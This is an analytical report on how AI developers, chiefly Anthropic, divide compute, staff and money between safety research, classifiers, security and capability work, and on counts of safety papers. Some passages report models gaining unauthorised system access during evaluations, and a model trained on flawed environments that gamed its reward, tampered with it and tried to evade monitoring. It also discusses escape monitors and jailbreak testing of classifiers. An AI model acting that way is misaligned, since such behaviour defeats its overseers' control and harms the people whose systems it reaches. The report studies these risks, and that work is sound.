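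The first reading is almost certainly right. More outlets adopted it, and it fits Business Today's report that Anthropic described both estimates as conservative. The rule about work that advances safety and capability equally would explain that description if both figures are safety shares, but it wouldn't explain why an estimate of agents' compute use was conservative. Ghaffary, in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, also treats 6% and 12% as the two ends of a range for safety, depending on the type of research. She calls the work "safety monitoring", which is probably loose wording, since Infobae's examples are kinds of research and testing.

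If 12% is safety's share of AI-led research, and AI-led research is part of the R&D total, the two figures put a limit on how much of the compute agents used. Let *a* be the share of R&D compute that went to AI-led research, and *r* be safety's share of the rest. Then:

0.12 × *a* + *r* × (1 − *a*) = 0.06

AI agents can have used at most half of the compute, since safety's share of the rest can't be negative. If agents used a quarter, safety got 4% of the rest, and if they used a tenth, it got about 5.3%. So safety's share was at least twice as high in AI-led research as in everything else.

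Safety's share of compute may be higher in AI-led research than in the rest of Anthropic's total because large training runs count as capability work and mostly fall outside AI-led research. These runs use so much compute that they would lower safety's share of the rest even if people and agents spent equal proportions of their time on safety. The published figures don't show training runs separately, so they can't confirm this explanation. Still, the difference in shares doesn't establish that Anthropic cares more about safety when it assigns work to agents than when it assigns work to people.

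### What is 6% worth in dollars?

Anthropic's share prospectus, the document a company files before selling stock to the public, allows a rough conversion into dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Six percent of that is about $356 million in half a year, or roughly $14 million a week.

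This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The week in July was typical of January to June, although it fell just after that period.
- The $5.93 billion covers the same activities as the "AI R&D compute" in Anthropic's post. It probably covers more, since it includes all of the company's internal use of Claude, and a lawyer who uses Claude to review a contract isn't doing AI research.
- An hour of safety compute costs as much as an hour of capability compute. Anthropic uses several kinds of chip and pays more for capacity it buys at short notice, so this is unlikely to be exactly true.
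- Free access cost the full $640 million. If it cost nothing, $6.57 billion would be left and the result would be $394 million.

The table shows how the result changes if the typical safety share was 4% or 8%, and if the R&D bill was different. The lowest bill applies if a quarter of the $5.93 billion went to internal use unrelated to R&D.

| R&D compute, first half of 2026 | Safety at 4% | Safety at 6% | Safety at 8% |
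|---|---|---|---|
| $4.45 billion | $178 million | $267 million | $356 million |
| $5.93 billion | $237 million | $356 million | $474 million |
| $6.57 billion | $263 million | $394 million | $526 million |

A few hundred million dollars in half a year therefore seems right, but the estimates are too rough to be much more precise than that. These sums include whatever Anthropic spent on evaluations, and perhaps on research against misuse, so they don't measure spending on misalignment alone. They also leave out salaries.

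The $356 million is about 4% of Anthropic's entire compute bill. The share is 6% if the total excludes compute used to serve customers, so anyone comparing two companies would need to check which total each had used.

The dollar amount can also grow quickly while the share stays the same. Tom's Hardware puts training, research and internal use at no less than $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025. At a 6% share, safety would have received about $72 million in that period and five times as much a year later. The post covers only a week in 2026, so it doesn't show whether safety received 6% in 2025.

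Compute for safety research probably costs far more than the people who use it. Dividing $356 million of compute for half a year by the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found at Anthropic gives about $3 million per person. The highest base salary in OpenAI's advert for a biological and chemical risk researcher was $445,000 for a full year. The comparison is crude because the 119 include people who don't do research, and Anthropic says the number is too low. But even with five times as many staff, the compute would cost about $600,000 per person for half a year.

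Intelligibberish had put Anthropic's workforce at about 1,500, which made the 119 safety staff 8% of it. But the prospectus gives a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September, according to Zvi, who read the public version closely. Those 119 people would be just over 2% of that, although Anthropic has presumably hired more safety staff since Glass.ai's search.

Investors reading the prospectus can't easily check the $356 million. The Indian Express reports that an earlier draft didn't disclose how much Anthropic had spent on safety research. In that draft, Anthropic warned that the returns on this spending were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled people. Tom's Hardware's breakdown of the public version has no line for safety either, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving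 customers.

There may be no separate safety budget for compute to disclose. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes the prospectus as describing Anthropic's compute as "a single, fungible pool". The company can move chips between safety research and customers as its needs change. This is efficient, but it means no fixed amount is set aside for safety when customers want more compute than the company can supply, which Anthropic says has consistently been the case.

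### Shares that others have promised or proposed

In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) over four years. That share is much more than 6%, but the pledge covered only alignment, while Anthropic's measure covers safety research in general.

Because the words "to date" tie the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in 2023, OpenAI could have kept its promise and still given alignment a smaller share of its later compute than the headline number suggests. Suppose its compute doubled every year and it gave alignment a fifth of the 2023 amount each year. Alignment's share would fall from 20% in the first year to 10% in the second, 5% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth, averaging about 5% of all the compute over the four years. Doubling is a cautious assumption for a frontier developer, since Anthropic's compute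 bill nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

The pledge remained in place after OpenAI closed Superalignment, the team it was meant for, in May 2024. Leike's complaint that safety had taken second place to products suggests he didn't think his team had been getting what it needed. The compute for alignment then became as hard to trace as the staff, because both were spread across teams that also had other work.

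A group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio asked for more in 2024. Gan summarises their proposal as spending at least a third of AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. For Anthropic, a third of $5.93 billion would be almost $2 billion in half a year, between five and six times the estimate above. But the proposal covers whole budgets, so salaries would count towards the third, and "ethical use" includes work that Anthropic may not have counted in its 6%. The gap is therefore probably smaller than a factor of five, though only a very broad definition of safety would close it.

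The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, wants minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. Larsen and Dean's plan for the project would instead cap capabilities research. In an example on the project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) imagine a company that puts 64% of all its compute into capabilities R&D and 4% into other R&D, such as safety research. Other R&D is therefore about 6% of the R&D total, the same as Anthropic's figure for safety. Under the cap, capabilities R&D would get 19% of all the company's compute and other R&D would get 11%.

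The shares look like this side by side:

| Source of the share | Share | Total it applies to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's measurement, July 2026 | 6% | R&D compute | Safety work |
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by 2023, over four years | Aligning superintelligence |
| Bengio and co-authors' proposal, 2024 | At least 33% | R&D budgets | Safety and ethical use |
| Dean and Larsen's example, before the cap | 6% | R&D compute | R&D other than capabilities |
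| Larsen and Dean's example, after the cap | 37% | R&D compute | R&D other than capabilities |

Safety research gains less in the last row than it seems to. Capabilities R&D loses 45 percentage points of the company's compute, but other R&D gains only 7. Most of the rest goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. Other R&D gets 2.75 times as much compute as before, but its share of R&D rises about sixfold because total R&D shrinks from 68% of the company's compute to 30%. A cap on capabilities research doesn't by itself guarantee more safety research, since the company can give the freed compute to customers. A minimum share for safety secures compute for safety research but could leave capabilities research almost untouched.

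In its post, Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety and limiting how much AI research agents can use, according to EconoTimes. The company also wrote that it would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated on a slower pace, so the 6% reflects what it does while competing with other developers, not necessarily what it thinks would be best.

Anthropic would like other developers to publish similar measurements, though it concedes that there is no standard method for making them. A figure from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would be comparable with the 6% only if the company had also excluded inference for customers and counted work with mixed benefits in the same way. In the invented example above, counting mixed projects in full instead of using Anthropic's rule nearly triples the share, so a less safety-minded company could report a higher number. Soni reports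 that, in the same week, OpenAI promised regular accounts of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, starting with six. These describe what went wrong but not what the company spends on prevention.

### Why a small share of compute can pay for a lot of research

Safety research tends to need less compute than training frontier models, as Anthropic pointed out when it published the figures. Someone designing a test for deception may spend months thinking and only a few hours running models, while a team training a new model can use more compute in a day than that person uses in a year. Safety research could therefore receive less than 10% of the compute even if both groups got everything they asked for.

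Some safety research needs little compute. In an automated safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments, shared their findings in a common forum and then tried again, according to The Next Web. They used $18,000, about 0.1% of the $14 million that Anthropic may spend on safety compute in a week. That weekly sum would pay for more than 700 such projects, but the company would struggle to find that many good questions, or enough people to check the answers, so more compute wouldn't necessarily have produced much more safety research.

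This is also a problem for the definitions that Dean and Larsen, and Westover and Sheffield, want to use. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little compute as negligible, and don't much mind how a company classifies them. That makes sense if the aim is to slow capabilities research that depends on large amounts of compute. But a good deal of safety research also needs little compute, and a measure that ignores it is weak evidence of whether misalignment gets enough attention.

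Compute is an imperfect guide to capability research too. ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports remarks that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made on 4 December 2026. He said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each, and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms as well as more compute. If he is right, a company that gives 94% of its R&D compute to capabilities isn't putting 94% of its intellectual effort there. An idea from a small experiment might advance safety or capability research more than a month of heavy computation.

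### When compute does the work of staff

Compute deserves more attention as AI agents take over more of the research. Human researchers use compute to run experiments, but a lack of good ideas can hold their work back however much compute they have. Agents also need compute to think, so a company that wants twice as much research from them can run twice as many without hiring anyone.

The agents' compute in the April project cost close to what two researchers at the top of OpenAI's advertised salary range would earn in a week, about $17,000 between them. The agents got much further than the two people who spent a week on the same problem. The problem had a numerical score, which suits agents that can try many approaches quickly. The same spending may well achieve less on questions where people can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one, and much of the difficulty of misalignment lies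 in questions like that.

Agents already do a large part of Anthropic's research. The company estimates that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D work, meaning it could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform. If every agent used the same amount of compute, and the 12% from July still held, the equivalent of about 3,600 of them would have been working on safety. That number is only an illustration, because some agents run experiments that use a lot of compute and others edit a few lines of code.

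Greater use of AI agents could raise safety's overall share of R&D compute without any change of policy. Suppose AI-led research used a quarter of R&D compute in July, so that safety got 12% of that quarter and 4% of the rest. If the AI-led part grew to half and both rates stayed the same, safety's overall share would rise from 6% to 8%. The share could instead fall if Anthropic gave its additional agents mostly capability work.

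A rising share of compute wouldn't guarantee that safety research keeps up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes an outside assessment that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If AI agents speed up capability research more than safety research, because capability gains are easier to score, safety could fall behind even with a constant share of compute. If agents are equally good at both, 6% of compute supports more safety research than it used to, but there is less time to do it.

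Outsiders can't yet check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the finding about speed, drew on internal data and interviews with staff. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic might object to publishing a detailed account of its compute use for the same reason. The company plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside it, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, and says they will monitor measurements like the 6%.

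## What do developers spend on safeguards, content policy and security?

Spending on preventing misuse is the worst-measured part of the comparison. Anthropic has published the share of its research compute that went to safety in one week, but no frontier developer, including Anthropic, seems to have published a total for safeguards, content policy and security. The public evidence, nearly all of it from Anthropic, consists of a few percentages for the overhead of one kind of classifier, some hours of outside testing, and a few announcements about staff changing jobs.

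The costs also take different forms. A classifier that runs on customers' requests makes those requests more expensive to serve, while investigators and policy writers are a salary cost. If a company withholds a model from the public, it loses sales, but its accounts don't record them as an expense. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap divides the company's preparations into security, safeguards, alignment and policy, but warns that many of its goals will need people from many departments to work across reporting lines, so payroll records alone would not show how much staff time goes to each area.

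### Classifiers on every request

Classifiers are the safeguard with the best cost data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that its system added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. One classifier checked the user's messages and another checked Claude's replies. The researchers had already cut the cost by building the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

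Most of that cost comes from running a second model alongside the first. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog estimates that using Haiku to filter Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost, and describes methods that instead reuse computations the main model already performs. The best method added only as much computation as one extra layer of the model.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built this idea into a two-stage system. A probe reads Claude's internal activity during every conversation. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the conversation too, and the system combines their scores. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the expensive classifier had to read only about 5.5% of conversations.

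The probe itself requires almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues give an example using Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. For each token (a word or part of one), a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations. Running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The 3.5% overhead that Cunningham and colleagues give for the new system is a share of the previous system's overhead, not of the cost of running Claude. If the previous system added about 23.7% to that cost, the new one adds about 0.8%. This agrees with Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which puts the extra cost at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

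Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were "close to 5% of total inference costs" in some models. This is higher than the 1% for Opus 4, but both figures can be right. A given classifier costs about the same to run on any model, so it takes a larger share of the bill for a small, cheap model than for Opus. Some models may also have still been using older classifiers when he wrote.

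Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, according to its prospectus. If classifiers accounted for 5% of that, they cost about $119 million.

The $119 million is a high-end illustration because it applies Amodei's figure for some models to all of them, and the newest system costs much less. The table compares three rates. The 2025 system's share is 19% because it adds 23.7% to the original cost, and that addition is 19% of the new total.

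| Classifiers' share of serving costs | Paying customers only ($2.38 billion) | With free access at its upper estimate ($3.02 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% (2026 system on Opus 4) | $24 million | $30 million |
| 5% (Amodei's figure for some models) | $119 million | $151 million |
| 19% (2025 system) | $456 million | $579 million |

The last row shows what Anthropic might have paid if it had run the 2025 system on everything and found no savings. It probably never paid that much, since Cunningham and colleagues write that the system's cost and the number of harmless requests it refused had limited its use.

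Anthropic's total spending on classifiers could be higher than any of these amounts. Amodei's 5% covers only biological weapons, and by August 2026 the company's public models also had classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity in real time. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much those add. The amounts also leave out the research that produced the classifiers, though some of that research may already be in the 6% of R&D compute that Anthropic counted as safety.

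Even so, $119 million is only a third of the roughly $356 million that the 6% figure implies for safety research compute over the same six months. It is also about 0.7% of Anthropic's revenue of $16.29 billion. Amodei worries that companies will drop their classifiers to save money, since no rule requires them to keep any. He writes that some other developers run classifiers and some don't, so scaling up Anthropic's spending would not give a reliable estimate for the industry.

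Anthropic's 2026 classifier system costs a small fraction of what its predecessor did, and the company found the new system harder to get past. A falling classifier bill therefore doesn't mean that a company cares less about misuse.

### Who investigates accounts and writes the rules?

Running a classifier costs little compared with serving Claude, but people have to build it, check what it flags and decide what it should block. Cunningham and colleagues' paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, and about half of them worked on infrastructure and monitoring, according to its list of contributions. They didn't all work on the project full time, so they amount to fewer than 29 FTEs. But McAleese's figure of 40 FTEs for the whole of Anthropic probably leaves out many of the engineers who keep this system running.

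At Anthropic, a Safeguards organisation does much of the work against misuse. According to a post by one of its research teams on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the organisation builds infrastructure for deployed models, puts safety mechanisms into practice and maintains the policies for users. Content policy therefore falls under safeguards, while "policy" in the company's roadmap means working out and advocating measures that governments could take. A search for employees with "policy" in their job title would find both the people who write rules about what Claude may produce and those who work on government measures.

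OpenAI publishes what its investigators find but doesn't seem to publish how many it employs. Its *Research and releases* page lists an investigation into influence operations that used AI, an update on preventing violence and protecting teenagers, and an article on applying safety requirements consistently across services that offer its models. Each implies a team of some size. Google DeepMind's equivalent staff are even harder to count, because its parent company has its own security and moderation staff, who presumably protect Google's AI products along with its others but wouldn't appear on a list of Google DeepMind's employees.

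The difference between the two surveys described earlier gives a crude estimate of how many people the developers together employ on safeguards, content policy and security, though neither survey was designed to count them. Glass.ai's broader search, which also covered xAI, found 288 more people than the 85 McAleese counted, and many of them probably do this work. But some must be misalignment researchers whom McAleese overlooked, and Glass.ai will have missed moderators and investigators who work for outside contractors.

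### Bounties and outside testers

Developers also pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. Anthropic invited 183 people to test its 2025 classifiers, and they spent more than 3,000 hours over two months and could earn up to $15,000, according to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts*. NeuronFeed is a news aggregator and a weak source, but its numbers give a sense of the scale. If every tester had earned the maximum once, Anthropic would have paid about $2.7 million. It probably paid far less, since none of them completed the full challenge.

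Testing the 2026 system took an estimated 1,736 hours, close to one person's working year. Even at an assumed $500 an hour, that would cost less than $1 million. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, also gave Anthropic operational help, and Anthropic presumably paid for it.

Some outside testing doesn't appear in a developer's budget. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the non-profit FAR.AI for testing versions of the system. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic credits the two government bodies with materially improving its security. If governments pay for those two bodies' testing, a survey of company spending would miss public money that helps reduce misuse of Claude.

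Bounties and outside testing are therefore a small but unusually visible part of the total. Companies have to advertise bounties to attract testers, but they don't have a similar reason to announce how many investigators they employ.

### The 150 engineers

The largest published number for security staff comes from a temporary move at Anthropic, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). In an effort that began in early April, the security team asked the whole company to put hardening its defences ahead of other work, including research where necessary. Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, had become an attractive target for well-funded attackers, and the company's own use of AI agents had outgrown its methods for controlling and monitoring access.

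Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers also temporarily left work on training new models to help with safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

Those 150 engineers outnumber the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai had found at Anthropic shortly before. If a repeat search in May had picked up the engineers' new jobs, it would have shown that Anthropic's safety staff had more than doubled. Another search in August might have shown a sharp fall, only because the company had finished the project.

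The move involved 150 engineers, or between 3% and 7% of Anthropic's employees. The range is wide because the company was growing so fast. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) gives a headcount of roughly 2,300 at the end of 2025, and the prospectus gives about 5,300 for September 2026. Observer's figure is also a better denominator for Glass.ai's search than the 1,500 employees that Intelligibberish reported. Using it lowers the share of safety staff from 8% to about 5%.

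If the engineers spent an average of three months on the project, they did about 38 years of work. At an assumed $500,000 per engineer per year, that would cost $19 million, less than a sixth of the higher illustrative figure for classifiers. This estimate leaves out the researchers who moved and the cost of shipping features late. But not all of the $19 million would have gone on preventing misuse. Reliability includes keeping Claude available to customers, and Anthropic doesn't say how it divided the engineers between security, reliability and privacy.

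Anthropic reallocated staff a second time in the autumn. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The additional 100 would be about 2% of the September headcount. Unlike the product engineers moved in April, the dozens already moved came mainly from teams that train and run models, so Anthropic was taking people away from capability work. But Amodei's announcement, as Mathur describes it, doesn't give a number for each of the four areas, so the move can't be divided between misalignment and misuse.

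Mathur also reports that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It was replacing software from outside suppliers with its own. Claude was helping to write the replacements, so some of the labour is counted as compute spending.

### Delays and restricted access

Some of the most expensive measures may involve little direct spending. Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the main purpose was to improve both the security of the model's weights and its alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) quotes him as saying that setbacks in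 launching models had led to "costly delays". He doesn't seem to have given an amount.

Estimating the cost of a delay would mean guessing how much Anthropic would have earned by releasing a model six weeks earlier, and how much it earned or discovered by using its chips in the meantime. A delay also gives Anthropic time to work on either risk, so there would be no good way to divide the cost between them. If Anthropic lost a hypothetical $500 million in sales, an accountant could reasonably assign all of it to security, all of it to alignment, or any mixture. A real loss of that size would exceed every other cost in this section.

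Restricted access raises a similar problem. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public in the spring of 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Its Project Glasswing programme instead gave access to more than 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Nvidia, so that they could strengthen their defences. The obvious cost is what other customers would have paid for Mythos.

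That cost may have been smaller than it seems. Because Anthropic was short of computing power, chips that weren't running Mythos for the public could run other Claude models for paying customers. The company lost only the extra amount those customers would have paid for Mythos. It may also have gained some business, since organisations that used Mythos to find flaws in their own software had a reason to keep buying from Anthropic.

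The programme's staff are also easy to overlook. Observer reports that Anthropic Labs, a unit that develops experimental products, was responsible for the rollout and governance of Mythos. Someone counting safeguards staff by department would put these people under product development, even while they were deciding who could use the company's most dangerous model.

Partners bear some of the costs too. After several incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. By default, testers should run cyber evaluations in an isolated environment without internet access, check the configuration each time, and have a monitor that can stop the test. The testing organisations pay the engineers who do this work.

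### A social network for comparison

Social-media companies are more open than AI developers about what they spend on trust and safety, which covers moderation, account enforcement and user protection. In January 2024, TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, told the US Senate that the company expected to spend more than $2 billion on it that year and had about 40,000 people doing the work. That is more than seven times Anthropic's entire workforce in September 2026. At the upper illustrative figure of $119 million per half-year, Anthropic's classifiers would cost about an eighth as much per year as TikTok's programme.

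Almost all of TikTok's work concerns ordinary harm, such as bullying, scams, nudity and accounts held by young children. TikTok spends so much partly because a social network shows one user's posts to millions of strangers, in many languages, and people have to review many of those posts. A chatbot mostly answers one person in private, and its developer can train the model not to write certain things. An AI developer therefore needs fewer moderators per user than TikTok does, so the $2 billion can't be used to estimate what OpenAI or Anthropic spends.

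Work on ordinary harm can easily dominate a budget. A developer with hundreds of millions of users deals with fraud, teenagers' safety and people in distress every day, but it may never encounter a terrorist capable of making a pathogen. OpenAI lists publications on violence, young users, influence operations and the severe cyber capabilities of its model GPT-6 Astra, but it does not say how much it spent on any of these areas. The bioweapons classifiers are an exception because they have both a published cost and a clear link to catastrophic harm.

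### Which of these costs also buy protection against a misaligned model?

Of these three kinds of work, security most plausibly counts toward preventing both misuse and misalignment. Anthropic now lists its own models hacking out of its systems, alongside theft of the weights, as a threat its security team must plan for. In the spring, it began blocking all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, which makes it harder for either an intruder or a model to send the weights out. Counting security engineers entirely under misuse would greatly overstate spending on misuse prevention.

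Classifiers can guard against misalignment or misuse, depending on what developers train them to detect. In August 2026 Anthropic described one that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Its cost belongs with misalignment or shared work because it is meant to contain the model, even though the software resembles a safeguard against misuse by users. OpenAI's *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment* covers monitors that read a model's internal activity to help detect and interrupt behaviour that breaks its policies, and the title lists both safety and alignment as purposes.

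A bioweapons classifier gives narrower protection. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating, to see what would happen without its usual quality checks. In simulations, the model would give advice on building bioweapons if the program grading it rewarded that. A classifier that reads the output could block such advice whether a terrorist had asked for it or the model gave it to get a high score. But the model would also tamper with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring, and a bioweapons classifier isn't built to detect either.

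Banning accounts does the least against misalignment, because it removes a user and leaves the model unchanged. Investigators may come across strange behaviour by the model while reading a suspicious user's conversations, and the research team within Anthropic's Safeguards organisation expects its work with the rest of the organisation to help it spot early signs of misalignment. This by-product is useful, but it hardly justifies counting half of every investigator's salary as misalignment work. Content policy and bounties for getting past classifiers are similar, because they mostly concern what a user can get a model to do.

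Restricted access can work against efforts to prevent misalignment. A company that trusts its users may switch off some safeguards for them, and Anthropic's partners use Mythos 5 without the cyber classifiers applied to its public models. In the incidents of summer 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations deliberately run without those safeguards, even though none of the testers meant any harm.

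## What do research papers and job adverts show about developers' priorities?

Developers keep their safeguards budgets private, but several researchers have counted the companies' papers, blog posts and job adverts to infer their priorities. They reason that a company worried about a problem will hire people to work on it, and that some of those people will publish their results. Anyone can repeat such a count without the company's help. But the company decides what to publish, and it may have good reasons to publish its work on one risk and say little about the other.

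Delaney and colleagues also wanted the counts to help governments and foundations avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway.

### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers for their 2024 report, all released by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They went through the companies' websites by hand and searched a preprint server for titles containing safety terms, keeping papers whose first author worked at one of the three companies. They sorted the papers by title and abstract, and used a language model to check the sorting.

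The table shows their 11 approaches, two of which had no papers. The last column is this report's judgement, not theirs. An approach counts as work on misalignment or misuse if their description of it mainly concerns that risk, and as shared if the description covers both.

| Approach | Aim | Papers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human judgements, even of answers that are hard to check | 31 | Misalignment |
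| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's inner workings into concepts people understand | 19 | Misalignment |
| Robustness | Keep a model reliable on strange or hostile inputs | 10 | Shared |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 | Shared |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce a model's tendency to gather power | 3 | Misalignment |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 | Misalignment |
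| Safety by design | Find fundamentally safer ways to build AI, for example with formal proofs | 2 | Misalignment |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Misuse |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple models that misbehave, in order to study them | 1 | Misalignment |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | Misalignment |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | Misalignment |

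By this rule, 59 papers are about misalignment, 2 are about misuse and 19 are shared. Unlearning is the only approach aimed mainly at misuse. Even unlearning might help against misalignment, because developers could use it to remove a model's knowledge of how people oversee it.

The ratio of misalignment papers to misuse papers depends heavily on how the 31 papers about human feedback are classified. Delaney and colleagues think the basic technique may also make chatbots less likely to give advice on committing crimes, which is a reasonable argument for moving the whole category to the shared group. The next table gives the number of misalignment papers per misuse paper with and without this change, under each of the three rules for shared work.

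| Rule for shared papers | Human feedback as misalignment | Human feedback as shared |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 30 | 14 |
| Split them evenly | 6 | 2 |
| Count them on both sides | 3.7 | 1.5 |

More papers address misalignment than misuse in every cell of the table. Misuse would lead only if papers on human feedback were counted as shared between the two categories and more than three-quarters of the shared papers were really about misuse.

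The sample underrepresents work on misuse, though. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out research on reducing the risks of systems already in use and research on making models harder to steal. These two areas cover much of what safeguards and security staff do. For example, the sample would not have included a paper on a better way to spot dangerous customers.

Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers (their table lists 19, so the 17 may predate a correction they made to the data). They suggest that the number of interpretability papers may reflect Anthropic's history and values more than any incentive that other developers share.

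### Research that companies have little reason to do

Because some research stays unpublished, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each approach in reputation, regulatory compliance and the usefulness of its products. They found few or no papers on three approaches for which they didn't expect companies' incentives to get much stronger: model organisms of misalignment, multi-agent safety and safety by design.

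Research on model organisms, such as deliberately built deceptive models, can create problems for a company. It may alarm the public, and legislators may respond with new rules. A company that has shown how its own kind of product can go wrong may also find it harder to defend itself in court after an accident. No single company has much to gain from work on multi-agent safety, because nobody may know whom to blame when several companies' systems cause harm together. Safety by design is a long-term bet that is unlikely to improve the next product.

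The table counts all three approaches as misalignment, so a large total can hide gaps. A company might publish dozens of papers on training models with human feedback, whose effects customers notice, and almost nothing on whether a model could deceive its developers. A funder who saw only the total of 59 papers might conclude that companies were doing enough about misalignment.

Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their count of zero for multi-agent safety understates Google DeepMind's work in that area. The company had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for how AI systems cooperate, but the paper on its second version had none of the study's search keywords in its title. Other relevant work had a first author from outside the company.

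The count is now out of date. Anthropic has since trained a model in flawed environments, effectively making it a model organism, and has published two papers on its classifiers. A new count would probably have more entries in both categories, although the ratio might not be very different.

### Where are the papers about misuse?

A broader search might have found the missing misuse research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) included work on both deployed products and models before release. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "risk" and "bias", then used an OpenAI model to discard papers that weren't about safety or reliability.

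That left 1,178 papers, of which 383 had an author at one of the companies and 795 at one of the universities. Another 2,157 corporate and 6,104 academic papers were on other topics. (Strauss and colleagues label this larger group "all" generative AI papers, but the four numbers add up to 9,439 only if this group excludes the safety papers.) Safety and reliability make up about 15% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Giving each institution credit only for its share of a paper's authors changes these percentages very little.

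The companies' safety papers are heavily concentrated in two of the eight categories, alignment and testing. The number of papers in both grew quickly, while the companies' interest in AI ethics and bias faded. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each have far more citations for their safety research than any of the six universities, so the companies' choice of topics probably influences what other researchers work on.

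Strauss and colleagues define their alignment category so broadly that it covers much more than misalignment. It includes making a model "functional, helpful, and harmless", so it could take in a paper on making a chatbot more obliging as well as one on deception. The testing category covers ordinary performance benchmarks as well as tests for dangerous abilities. Misuse has no category of its own. Ransomware and phishing come under the risks of deployed products, while attacks on models and theft of weights come under privacy and security. Working out the ratio of misalignment research to misuse research would therefore require going back to the papers.

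Strauss and colleagues found only four papers in the whole collection on moderation and filtering, the everyday safeguards of a deployed product. One is about using language models to review adverts for Google Ads, and another is about moderating toxic content. Judging by their titles, neither appears to study how to stop people from misusing a chatbot.

They also searched separately for high-stakes topics, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation, and found them in only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones. The misinformation search, which included spam and phishing, comes closest to covering ordinary misuse. It returned the equivalent of 8 corporate papers and 53 academic ones, after adjusting for authorship.

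Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to commercial incentives and partly to a concern with existential risk, which leads researchers to treat the model itself as the source of danger. That may explain why alignment is popular, but it doesn't explain very well why there are only four papers on filtering. Anthropic, at least, runs filters on a large scale, but most work on filtering doesn't become papers.

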